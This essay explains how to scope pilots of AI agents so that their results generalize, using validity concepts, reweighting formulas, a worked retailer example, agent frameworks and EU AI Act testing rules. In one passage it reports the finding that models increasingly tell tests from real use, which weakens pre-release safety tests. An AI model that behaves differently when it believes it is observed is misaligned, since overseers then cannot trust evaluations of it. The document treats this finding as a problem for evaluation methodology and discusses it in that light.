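# Defining the task scope of AI agent pilots so that their results generalize

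## What a pilot of an AI agent is meant to show

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step work by using tools and taking actions, with some independence from its user. For example, a customer service agent might read a customer's message, look up the order, issue the refund and write back, whereas an assistant would only draft a reply for a clerk to check and send. In practice, agents often have only modest independence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and checks for risks without help, but its developers fixed the order of the steps. Of the agents in the paper's survey, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

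Before giving an AI agent a whole stream of work, a firm or public body can run a pilot, which is a time-limited deployment on part of that work, using real cases, to inform a decision about wider deployment, or rollout. A case is one instance of the work, such as a single customer request. The workload is all the cases the agent would face after rollout, in their real proportions.

The inference behind a pilot is that an agent observed to do well on the pilot's cases will also do well on the workload. That conclusion is a forecast about cases nobody has seen yet, and often about people and offices that took no part in the pilot.

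A retailer might want an agent for all its customer requests, of which half are order status questions and simple refunds, 20% are billing disputes, 20% are account changes, and 10% are complaints that involve several issues. Each of these groups is a task class, meaning a group of cases alike enough to sample and report together. Good results on order status and simple refunds would be encouraging for that half of the workload but would show very little about the rest, even though these requests are a tempting place to start because they are plentiful, staff can check an answer in seconds, and a mistake does little harm. The agent can answer a status question by reading one record, whereas to settle a complaint it may have to compare two invoices with what somebody promised on the phone and then decide who is right.

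Success on complaints is weaker evidence that an AI agent can handle easy requests than it would be for a new employee, since someone who can untangle a messy complaint can surely look up an order. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the performance of leading AI systems as "jagged" because they do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. It also reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes results from safety tests before release harder to trust. That problem should affect a pilot on live requests less than a test on invented ones, which is a decent reason to run a pilot, but using live requests doesn't help with the cases that the pilot leaves out.

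### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists have worked on this sort of inference for decades. Much of their vocabulary comes from William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, whose 2002 textbook on experiments distinguishes four kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies them to trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. Such trials measure what people achieve with AI rather than what an agent does on its own, but the definitions apply to agents with little change.

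Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. If the retailer counts a request as resolved once the conversation closes, a customer who gives up counts as a success. The guidelines warn in particular about measures such as speed, which are easy to score and which AI can improve without improving the quality that matters.

A pilot has internal validity if it shows that the agent caused the measured change. Suppose average handling time falls during the pilot, but the retailer also repaired its parcel-tracking page that month. Handling time may have fallen only because the repair stopped difficult requests from arriving. Trials of AI carry extra risks to internal validity because people in the comparison group may secretly use AI tools, or the vendor may update the model halfway through.

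Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the figure drawn from them. A handful of complaints is too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, however carefully staff judged each one.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for cases, people, settings, agent versions and outcomes other than those tested. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* quotes a textbook that defines it as "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes".

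A pilot can be strong on one of these and fail on another. The retailer could assign refund requests at random to the agent or to staff, judge every answer carefully, collect thousands of cases, and still learn nothing about billing disputes. Conversely, a pilot that includes every kind of request at every office but lacks a sound comparison produces a figure for the whole workload that has no clear meaning. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, and stating explicitly which people, tasks and organisations the finding is meant to cover.

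### Four directions of generalization

"Will it generalize?" is too vague a question to design a pilot around. The political scientists Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, break it into four parts: units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They begin with what an experiment estimates, which is an average difference:

average over P of [ Y(T=1, c) − Y(T=0, c) ]

P is the group of units in the experiment, T=1 means that a unit gets the treatment and T=0 that it doesn't, Y is the outcome, and c is the context in which all this takes place. The person who has to decide about a policy wants a different quantity. With a prime on everything that belongs to the target, it is:

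average over P′ of [ Y′(T′=1, c′) − Y′(T′=0, c′) ]

Each prime marks a place where the two can differ. In an agent pilot, the units are the cases and the users who bring them. The treatment is the agent configuration, which consists of the model version, instructions, tools, data access and limits. The outcome depends on the success criterion, the rule the firm fixes in advance to decide whether the agent handled a case correctly. The contexts are the sites, each a team, office or firm with its own staff, systems and data.

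An agent's performance can vary widely with the cases it is given and how it is configured. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agent products on 94 tasks drawn from the work of seven companies. Scores ranged from 62.0 out of 100 on technology research to 30.0 on human resources tasks such as screening résumés. The same underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 inside Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 inside OpenAI's Codex, so the model's name alone is a poor description of what a firm piloted. A newer model may not be a safe substitute either. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running beside new ones because the upgrade broke the agent's workflow.

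The outcome direction is easier to overlook. Experimenters often measure something soon after the treatment even though they care about what happens much later. Our retailer might check the same day whether the refund was for the right amount, while its finance department cares whether the customer disputes the charge two months later.

Egami and Hartman treat a characteristic as part of the units if it varied within the experiment, and as part of the context if it didn't. Suppose some of the retailer's offices use an old billing system and others a new one. If the pilot covers both and the rollout differs only in their mix, an analyst can reweight the results, provided that no unmeasured factor affected both which cases entered the pilot and how well the agent did on them. If the pilot covers only offices with the new system, there are no data from the old one to reweight. The analyst then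 has to argue, from knowledge of how the agent uses billing records, that the difference doesn't matter or that some measured feature of the offices accounts for all of it. The analyst needs the same kind of argument for any class of tasks the pilot left out.

Egami and Hartman think mismatches in treatments and outcomes are much harder to correct afterward, and they advise experimenters to make both as close as possible to the real target from the start. For a pilot, this means running the configuration the firm intends to roll out and judging it by the result the firm cares about.

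How much of a pilot's result must generalize depends on the decision it informs. Egami and Hartman distinguish generalizing the size of an effect from generalizing only its sign, which takes weaker assumptions. A researcher testing a theory may need only the sign, but a firm weighing the agent's benefits against its price needs to know the size, at least roughly. Academic experimenters rarely address generalization directly. Egami and Hartman found a formal analysis of external validity in the main text of 11% of the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

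### How firms evaluate agents now

Both formulas subtract one quantity from another, but many firms have only a success rate and nothing to compare it with. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, keeping 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Only 39% compare their agent with a non-agentic baseline, such as existing software or people doing the work. Another 26% say that no meaningful baseline exists. A fair comparison can be hard to define, as with one human resources agent that replaced a mixture of staff procedures and old software. Among practitioners who did evaluate an alternative, 83% prefer the agent, but they all described agents that had reached deployment, so the figure excludes teams that tried an agent and gave up on it.

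In the interviews, 75% of the teams evaluate without a benchmark set, which is a curated collection of tasks with expected answers. They rely instead on A/B tests (which send some live cases to one version and some to another), user feedback and monitoring. Of the five teams that do have a set, one built it from scratch with expert labels and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Live cases may resemble the workload better than an old test set does, so the lack of a set doesn't ruin external validity. But when the vendor changes the model or somebody rewrites the instructions, a team without a fixed set cannot rerun the same cases to see what changed.

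Of the 31 survey respondents who answered the question about validation, 74% rely on experts, operators or users to check outputs. The survey's percentages are best read as rough, because Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and offer their results as qualitative evidence about practice rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

In December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues surveyed companies with ties to one startup accelerator, and 27 of the 50 they invited replied. After a model update or a change of prompt, 63% had low confidence that the new version was better, and 7.4% had none. About a quarter (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, and three companies (11.1%) had structured test data with an automated pipeline. Developers did the testing as a side task at 70.4% of the companies. These are young firms selling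 AI products, and a bank or a ministry may well be more careful. Still, a company that can't tell whether a new version is better than the old one is badly placed to say that a pilot of the old one still applies.

### The 95% figure and other counts of pilots

The best-known statistic about AI pilots, that 95% of them fail, does not measure any of this. It spread after Estrada (2025), citing a report from MIT's NANDA initiative called *The GenAI Divide*, wrote in *Fortune* that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue growth while the vast majority stall.

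Rob Wiblin (2026), of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that 60% of all the organisations in the sample had investigated custom AI tools for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran such a pilot. Among the 20% that did, about a quarter succeeded.

Even the one-quarter figure is uncertain. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) points out that the chart behind these figures has no sample sizes or explanation of how its groups relate. Wiblin thinks the 5% is based on 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. Success also required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a tool that only broke even counted as a failure. The main reason respondents gave for stalled pilots was unwillingness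 to adopt new tools, which concerns the organisation rather than how well the tool handled its cases.

Even a sounder survey would count how many pilots led to a rollout, while a rollout decision depends on whether the pilot showed what the agent can do. If a well-designed pilot showed the retailer that its agent cannot handle billing disputes, and the retailer dropped the agent, the survey would record a failure even though the pilot gave the retailer the information it needed. It would also record a success if the retailer rolled out the agent because it handled easy refunds well.

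The consulting firm Deloitte has published several figures of this type, with different denominators. In a 2025 study cited on its site, 14% of organisations had agent systems ready to deploy and 11% were using them in production. EMARKETER's *Enterprise AI adoption lags as strategy gaps slow deployments* gives the same 11% and reports that 38% of technology leaders were at organisations piloting agents. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 15% of 501 US leaders surveyed between April and June 2026 had scaled up coordinated groups of agents across departments. The difference between 11% and 15% does not show slow growth, because the later survey included only organisations that were at least piloting agents and asked about something more ambitious than having one in production. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* reports that 25% of organisations have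 moved more than 40% of their AI pilots into production, counting AI of every kind.

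## What a task scope has to specify

A task scope is a written statement of a pilot's cases, actions, settings, success criterion and human review. A pilot can easily start with a much shorter statement. For example, the retailer's managers might ask two teams whether the agent can "handle customer queries", and promise a rollout if it gets at least 90% of them right.

Suppose also that the agent, working without help, correctly handles 96% of order status questions and simple refunds, 80% of account changes, 50% of billing disputes and 30% of complaints (the figures are only illustrative). The first team connects it to the chat window on the parcel-tracking page, where 90% of requests are order status questions or simple refunds and 10% are account changes. The agent handles 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 80% = 94.4% of these requests correctly. The second team gives it everything in the general inbox,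 where requests arrive in the same proportions as in the whole workload. The agent handles 0.5 × 96% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 77% of those correctly.

The first team tested the agent on questions about a parcel and recommends the rollout. The second tested it on disputes over two invoices and advises against it. Neither team made a mistake, because both tasks are customer queries. The teams did agree to let the agent work without help and to count only correct outcomes. Under the managers' wording, the first team could also have corrected the agent's replies before sending them, or counted every closed chat as a success.

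A usable scope has nine fields: the workload, the rules for including and excluding cases, the permitted actions and tools, the data and environment, the agent configuration, the success criterion, the oversight policy, the required reliability, and the conditions for stopping or handing over. Each field supports a particular inference, which fails if the field is blank.

### Which cases the result describes

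The workload comes first because a success rate is an average, and an average needs a population. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a procedure for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy. In slightly simplified notation, they define reliability as:

R(π) = average over all cases x in D of u(x)

D is the population of cases. The oversight policy, π, determines which of the agent's cases a person reviews, approves or takes over. The outcome u(x) is 1 if the agent and its reviewers handle case x successfully and 0 if they don't. If D is undefined, the pilot's average covers only the cases that happened to turn up, and the retailer can't infer a success rate for the rollout from it. To define D, the retailer has to name the channels, the customers and the period, which matters because returns after Christmas change the workload. Chatrath and colleagues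 also assume that the test cases are independent random draws from D, which is true only if the firm selects them that way.

Inclusion and exclusion rules determine which part of the workload enters the pilot. Without them, staff decide case by case and may well keep the awkward requests for themselves. The success rate then describes only the requests that staff felt comfortable giving to an agent, and it won't carry over to a rollout in which software routes the requests. The rules should also require a count of the requests they exclude. If they exclude billing disputes, the result covers at most 80% of the retailer's workload, however large the pilot is.

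### What the firm is testing

The scope has to list the agent's permitted actions and tools, because a pilot in which the agent drafts refunds for a clerk gives little evidence about a rollout in which it issues them. The list also helps to explain failures. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) compares an agent without written limits to a recruit who doesn't know what is off limits. Such an agent may access systems it isn't authorized to use, and after an accident nobody can tell whether the model reasoned badly or the manager never set a limit. The retailer would then not know whether to replace the agent or rewrite its permissions.

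The scope has to specify the data and environment because an agent can fail through a setting unrelated to its model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank for money laundering. The agent ran in shadow mode, working alongside the bank's normal process without making the decisions. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, and a simulation then exposed a faulty setting that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. This is an anecdote with few cases, but a pilot on customers with unaccented names could have run for months without revealing the fault. Unless the scope records which data the agent reads and how they reach it, nobody can infer that a good result will hold at an office with a different system.

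The agent configuration identifies which agent produced the result. If this field is blank, the retailer can't be sure the agent it rolls out in March is the one it tested in October, because the vendor may have changed the model or the retailer's staff may have rewritten the instructions. The *AlphaEval* scores showed that a model name isn't enough, so the field should record every part of the configuration and state what happens if any part changes during the pilot.

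### How the firm will judge the result

Chatrath and colleagues separate measuring an agent's work from judging it. An evaluator first turns the record of the work into several measurements, and a rule written in advance specifies which combination of them counts as success. In their main example, an agent reads a hospital record and decides whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Besides a correct verdict, the rule can require the agent to use the right time window and cite evidence from the record. The agent may also answer that the data are missing or medically ambiguous, and that can be the right outcome.

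If the scope has no success criterion, the retailer can infer that the agent finished working on its cases but not that it resolved them. Park warns about agents that treat a successful call to another program as proof that the job is done. For example, the payment system might accept the retailer's refund request, but the customer's bank might reject the refund an hour later.

When a task scope leaves the oversight policy blank, it's unclear how much of the pilot's success came from the agent and how much from the people overseeing it. If experienced clerks quietly corrected one reply in five, the retailer can't infer how the agent would do with fewer or less patient clerks. Writing "human in the loop" as the policy doesn't help much. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, lists nine roles such a person can have, including correcting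 the system and being accountable for it, and argues that vagueness about the role hides risks.

The scope has to state the required reliability before the pilot starts. Otherwise, managers can call a result of 77% a promising start or a failure, depending on what they already thought of the agent. Chatrath and colleagues also let a firm set a limit on losses, for work in which a few severe failures matter more than the average result. Their procedure can show that none of the candidate oversight policies meets the target, in which case the evidence doesn't support deploying the agent on those terms. A pilot is a weak test if its scope doesn't allow for that result.

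The last field should give the agent a rule for handing a case to a person and the firm a rule for suspending the pilot. If neither rule exists, staff will probably step in when something looks wrong. That protects customers, but the retailer wouldn't know which serious failures staff had prevented, so it could not infer that failures after the rollout would be as mild as those in the pilot.

### The retailer's scope, filled in

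The same pilot might have the following scope, again with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workload | All requests that private customers send by chat or email over a full year: 50% order status questions and simple refunds, 20% billing disputes, 20% account changes, 10% complaints |
| Inclusion and exclusion | A random one in ten of these requests, from every office. Staff exclude letters from lawyers and messages in languages other than English, and log the number of each |
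| Actions and tools | The agent may read orders, invoices and past messages, send replies, change addresses, issue refunds up to £100 and propose billing settlements. It may not change passwords or bank details |
| Data and environment | The live order system, and both the old and the new billing system |
| Agent configuration | One model version, one set of instructions and one list of tools, all on file before the first case. If the vendor changes the model, the retailer reports the cases before and after the change separately |
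| Success criterion | The action follows the refund and billing rules, the reply agrees with the records, and the customer neither writes again about the matter within 14 days nor disputes the charge within 60 |
| Oversight policy | Staff approve every billing settlement and every refund above £50, and leave other cases alone unless the agent hands them over. A log keeps the agent's version beside the final one |
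| Required reliability | At least 90% of all admitted cases end correctly, and at least 80% in each task class, including cases that staff reviewed or took over. Staff step into no more than 40% of cases |
| Stopping and handover | The agent hands over if the customer asks for a person, if two records conflict, or after 15 steps. The retailer suspends the pilot if the agent reveals one customer's data to another |

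Under this scope, the managers can no longer use the first team's 94.4% to answer their question, because the chat window received no billing disputes or complaints, which make up 30% of the workload. The second team's 77% is still a useful estimate of what the agent achieves alone. The retailer would then have to find out whether review raises it to 90% while staff step into no more than 40% of cases. Without that limit, an agent could pass by handing every case to staff.

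### Three formal versions

Researchers have proposed more formal ways to write such a document. READY, the framework of Chatrath and colleagues, divides it into three specifications:

- The workflow specification contains the type of work, the population of cases, the sample for the test, and the environment with its tools and data.
- The evaluation specification contains the evaluator, the success rule, and the signals that an oversight policy may use, such as the agent's stated confidence.
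- The deployment specification contains the candidate oversight policies, the target reliability, a model of how human oversight works, a model of costs, and any limit on risk.

Because the deployment requirements are specified separately, a firm can reuse its evidence when those requirements change. For example, if the finance department later asks for 95% instead of 90%, analysts can test other policies on the saved results, as long as reviewers only accept or take over finished work. If a reviewer's intervention would change what the agent does next, the analysts need new runs.

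Tuan and Sanyal start from what an agent may do. Their agent operational envelope is a tuple, or ordered list, with five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

In the envelope, Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject areas in which the agent may reason, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulations that bind its decisions, and Λ its level of autonomy. In the paper's example, a compliance agent at a financial technology company may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report with the authorities, and escalate, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. Its subject areas are money laundering, customer identity and sanctions, and one of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer about a suspicious activity report. At autonomy level L0, a person approves every action. At L1, a person approves the agent's plan. At L2, the compliance agent's level, the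 agent acts within its bounds and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3, the agent works alone and reports afterward. A run complies with the envelope only if every step does.

The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. The engineering body SAE International uses it in its standard J3016 for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to AI systems generally, arguing that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model across all its possible uses. Evidence that a car drives safely on a highway in clear weather doesn't show that it can cope with city streets or storms. Similarly, a firm should assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended application. Khlaaf's categories are the application, the people involved, the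 ways harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. These categories are more useful for listing hazards than for predicting success rates.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, adapt the domain to agents built on language models. They treat it as a certified subset of the world states the agent could meet, with five dimensions: physical, perceptual, contextual (such as time of day), governance, and social. Within the domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, permitted tools, and the number of steps it may take before a checkpoint. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Software blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in that room, and lets the robot use a dim corridor at limited speed.

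| Field | READY | Agent operational envelope | Operational design domain with autonomy envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Population of cases and a sample from it | None | None |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Follow from the population | Subject areas | The domain's conditions |
| Actions and tools | Tools in the environment | Permitted actions | Permitted actions and tools |
| Data and environment | Execution environment | None | Physical, perceptual and contextual conditions |
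| Agent configuration | Open, so that testers can compare agents | In a separate certificate | None |
| Success criterion | Evaluator and success rule | None, only rules the agent must not break | None |
| Oversight policy | A set of candidate policies | One of four autonomy levels | Autonomy level and steps before a checkpoint |
| Required reliability | Target rate, with an optional limit on risk | Outside the tuple, as a pass mark that rises with autonomy | Outside the domain, as a probability for each safety layer |
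| Stopping and handover | Part of the oversight policy | Escalation at level L2 | Restriction or human takeover outside the domain |

Of the three, only READY includes both a workload and a success criterion, so only READY supports a forecast of how often the agent will succeed. The envelope supports a claim about the agent's conduct, but a compliance agent could stay inside its envelope by escalating every case, without saving anyone any work. However, READY doesn't list forbidden actions separately, so a firm that cares about them has to write them into the success rule or the environment. The retailer could reasonably use an envelope to fill in its field for actions and tools, and READY for most of the rest.

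The evidence for these formats is still thin. Chatrath and colleagues tried theirs only on the hospital audits. Tuan and Sanyal tested whether structured knowledge of an industry helps generate good test scenarios for an agent. Their scenarios covered 48.3% of the relevant regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for a common method based on invented user profiles, but the advantage over simply prompting a model was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. They did not test whether an agent with a written envelope performs as expected after deployment. Park proposes an "agentic job description" with a mission, a workplace, a scope that includes no-go zones, reference material and an evaluation method. Park applies it to business travel and equipment maintenance as a proof of concept, without measuring its effect.

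### Clinical trials and EU law

Medical researchers have long had to specify the scope of a trial before it begins. SPIRIT-AI, the 2020 extension of the SPIRIT recommendations for trial protocols, covers trials of AI systems. According to the summary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, it requires a protocol to specify the system's intended use, its input data, the interface between the system and its users, and a plan for handling model updates. In a pilot's task scope, these correspond roughly to the workload and inclusion rules, the data and environment, the oversight policy, and the agent configuration. Researchers have to settle them in advance because anyone who has seen the results can find reasons to exclude the bad ones, such as unsuitable patients or an outdated version of the system.

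The parallel is weaker for updates, because SPIRIT-AI assumes a medical setting with a stable product, clinical outcomes and an established regulator, whereas an agent may change at any time. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends pinning the model version during the study. It also recommends stating what further evidence would justify extending the findings. A firm that already expects to widen its agent's work could sensibly add this as a tenth field.

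Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a provider that tests a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions before release, outside a regulatory sandbox, must draw up a real-world testing plan. The plan has to describe the test's objectives, methodology, monitoring, organisation and conduct, and its geographical, population and temporal scope. The Act's definition of the plan doesn't mention a success criterion or a model version, though a good methodology would include both. The European Commission must specify the plan's detailed elements in implementing acts.

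The provider must submit the plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test may last up to six months and may be extended by up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The provider must report any serious incident, and must suspend or end the test if it doesn't fix the problem immediately. These safeguards protect participants but somewhat reduce external validity, because people who consent may differ from people who refuse, and a test of reversible decisions gives no direct evidence about irreversible ones.

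Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the classification rules and main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but not Article 60. It also extended Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products.

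Most customer service pilots would fall outside Article 60. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, and migration and border control among the high-risk areas. The retailer's agent for refunds and complaints falls in none of these, but an agent that screened its job applicants would probably fall under employment. Article 60 also concerns tests before a provider puts a system on the market or into service, so it ordinarily wouldn't apply to a trial of a product already on sale.

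### Recognizing a case at intake

A scope works only if staff, or the software that routes requests, can tell whether a case is inside it when the case arrives. In the architecture of Bensalem and colleagues, software estimates the state of the world from sensor data and then returns a yes or no. This is feasible for a dim corridor or a closed room, although a wrong estimate would still produce a wrong verdict. It is harder for a customer's message. "Where is my refund?" may be a simple status question or the fifth message in a dispute over a refund that the retailer refused in March, and nobody can tell which without looking into the case.

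If the boundary depends on facts that emerge later, staff can move it after seeing the result, even with honest intentions. Suppose the retailer admits 1,000 requests to a pilot meant only for easy ones, and the agent gets 880 right. Staff review the 120 failures and decide that 50 were really complaints, which the scope excludes. The success rate rises from 88% to 880/950, or 92.6%, and the agent passes the 90% mark. After the rollout, though, the software will keep sending the agent complaints that look like easy requests.

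The retailer can avoid this by basing its rules on what is visible at intake, such as the language of the message, the value of the order, or whether the account has an open dispute. Every admitted case then stays in the count, whatever it turns out to be. Clinical researchers follow a similar principle, called intention to treat, when they analyse patients in the groups they originally assigned them to. The retailer can wait until staff have investigated a case to sort it into a task class for the report, as long as the person who sorts it doesn't know how well the agent did.

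Before the pilot, the retailer can easily check its rule by giving two clerks the same 200 old requests, showing only the information available when each request arrived, and asking each clerk to mark which ones the agent should get. If they disagree about 40 of them, the retailer should rewrite the rule or include the doubtful requests in the pilot as well.

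## From the pilot's cases to the whole workload

Even if every clerk applies the intake rule in the same way, the requests that enter a pilot may be easier or harder than those the agent will handle after the rollout, depending largely on who or what selects them. The retailer then has to use the pilot's results to estimate the success rate on a different mix of requests. This calculation is simple for the classes of request that the pilot covered, but the retailer has no results for the others.

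### How cases get into a pilot

Pilot teams often pick the cases themselves, usually for sensible reasons. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of AI-assisted programming at WhatsApp. In 2024 the team used a language model to fix lint issues (automatic warnings about questionable code). The system followed a fixed sequence of steps and the model only rewrote short passages, so it had less independence than the agents WhatsApp's engineers used a year later. The team chose 11 types of issue based on business need and what the models of the time could handle. They acknowledge that selecting use cases this way may overstate how effective AI is, compared with a random selection of tasks.

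Developers accepted 100% of the unedited AI-written changes for one of the 11 types and 9% for another. Calculated from the published counts, the overall rate was about 36%. The most common type made up nearly two-thirds of the changes and had a rate of 31%; without it, the overall rate would have been about 45%. Difficulty does not explain all of this variation. Two types with high rates (83% and 87%) had dedicated reviewers, while fixes for the most common type went to code owners across the organisation, who ignored many of them.

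Selection also happened within a type. The team wanted to remove more than 3,000 uses of an unsafe code library. Developers accepted 252 of the 632 AI-generated changes unedited and 312 after editing, and abandoned 68, which Mao and colleagues report as a success rate of 89%. The 632 changes don't include uses that the team judged too rare or too difficult for AI, or that somebody fixed by hand to finish the job. The 89% therefore probably overstates how the system would have done on all the uses.

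Software can also select the requests. If the retailer's routing program sends the agent only requests that the program can classify with confidence, the agent gets the clearly worded ones and staff get the confusing ones. A filter can also make a sample harder than real work. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark rather than a pilot, consists of 233 tasks drawn from 22 existing benchmarks. It excludes tasks that couldn't be scored reliably and then, from the remainder, overly simple ones, including single-step tasks that one AI model solved three times out of three. This is a reasonable way to tell strong agents apart, but the scores may well understate how well an agent would do on a workload full of easy requests. A firm could easily filter for reliable scoring in its own pilot without noticing. If the retailer admits only requests whose correct answer a clerk can look up, it leaves out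 the complaints in which somebody has to decide who is right.

Some filters protect people's privacy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release, mostly from past ChatGPT conversations. These conversations come only from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, so the estimates best represent those users' traffic.

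If users choose which cases to submit, they can bias a pilot's results in either direction. A customer who clicks on a chat button probably has a quick question, which would make the agent look better than it would on the whole workload. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite bias in an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers. The 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low (a time saving of 18% for developers from an earlier study and 4% for new recruits,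 both with wide margins of error). Random assignment couldn't correct this, because it came after the developers had decided what to submit.

A random draw from the log of incoming requests avoids these biases, since no one's judgment or preference affects which requests go in. But it still misses any work the log doesn't cover, such as phone calls that nobody logs or, if the log is from May, Christmas returns. A small random sample will also contain few or no rare cases. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) warns that an evaluation built from convenient, clean or popular cases may omit rare events with serious consequences. It recommends dividing the possible cases into regions, using criteria such as task type and severity of consequences, and sampling to cover both the frequent work and the rare, serious failures.

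### The retailer's 91%

Suppose the retailer had let team leaders choose the pilot's cases instead of taking a random one in ten. They pick mostly order status questions and simple refunds, add a few billing disputes and account changes, and leave out complaints. The retailer has also reconfigured its agent since the two teams tried it. The table shows the new success rates, which are invented, like the old ones. The last two columns show each success rate multiplied by the class's share of the cases.

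| Task class | Share of pilot | Share of workload | Agent's success rate | Points in pilot | Points in workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status and simple refunds | 80% | 50% | 95% | 76 | 47.5 |
| Billing disputes | 10% | 20% | 70% | 7 | 14 |
| Account changes | 10% | 20% | 80% | 8 | 16 |
| Complaints | 0% | 10% | 40% | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 91 | 81.5 |

The agent handled 91% of the pilot's requests correctly but would handle 81.5% of the full workload. The whole difference comes from the mix of requests, because the agent is no worse at any class of them. Failures more than double, from 90 in every 1,000 requests to 185.

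The retailer can't fill in the whole table, though, because it has never seen the agent handle a complaint and doesn't know about the 40%. What it can do is take the three success rates it has measured and apply the workload's shares to them:

0.5 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 77.5%

Complaints, the remaining tenth of the workload, add nothing to the overall resolution rate if the agent fails them all and 10 points if it resolves them all. The pilot's results therefore support a range of 77.5% to 87.5%, which is below the reported 91%.

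A range may be all the retailer needs. If the agent must handle 90% of cases without help from staff, it falls short even if it handles every complaint perfectly. If it must handle only 75%, it passes however badly it does on complaints. The retailer needs to test the agent on complaints before deciding only if the requirement falls inside the range, as 80% does.

### The formula and its two assumptions

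Replacing the pilot's shares with the workload's is called reweighting. For a success rate, the formula is:

success rate on the workload = sum over all classes k of w(k) × p(k)

Here w(k) is the share of class k in the workload, and p(k) is the agent's success rate on class k in the pilot. Strictly, p(k) should be the success rate on class k in the workload, which nobody has observed. Reweighting uses the pilot's rate instead, and justifying this requires two assumptions.

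Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, sets them out for trials of energy-saving programmes at different sites. He closely follows *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005), which is about predicting how well a job training scheme would work somewhere new. X stands for the recorded characteristics of a case, and S is 1 for cases in the trial and 0 for cases in the target population. As before, Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it.

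- External unconfoundedness: among cases with the same X, S is independent of Y(1) − Y(0). In other words, once we know a case's recorded characteristics, learning that it was in the trial tells us nothing more about how much the treatment would help.
- External overlap: for every value of X in the target population, the probability that S = 1 is above 0 and below 1. For a pilot, the important half is that every kind of case in the workload had some chance of getting in.

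If both hold, and the trial itself assigned the treatment properly, then:

average effect in the target = average, over the X of the target, of [ mean of Y when T=1, S=1, given X − mean of Y when T=0, S=1, given X ]

The part in brackets is the effect the trial found for one kind of case. The analyst calculates it for each kind, then averages the results, weighting each kind by its share of the target. The retailer did the same with its three classes, except that it had no comparable staff results to subtract.

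Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, point out that carrying over the difference between two treatments requires a weaker assumption than carrying over the average outcome under one of them. If the pilot's billing disputes were unusually easy, for example, the agent might get 70% right and clerks 85%, compared with 60% and 75% on typical disputes. The pilot would then give the correct 15-point gap but overstate the agent's success rate on typical disputes by 10 points. A firm that measures only its agent's success rate, as many do, has to rely on the stronger assumption.

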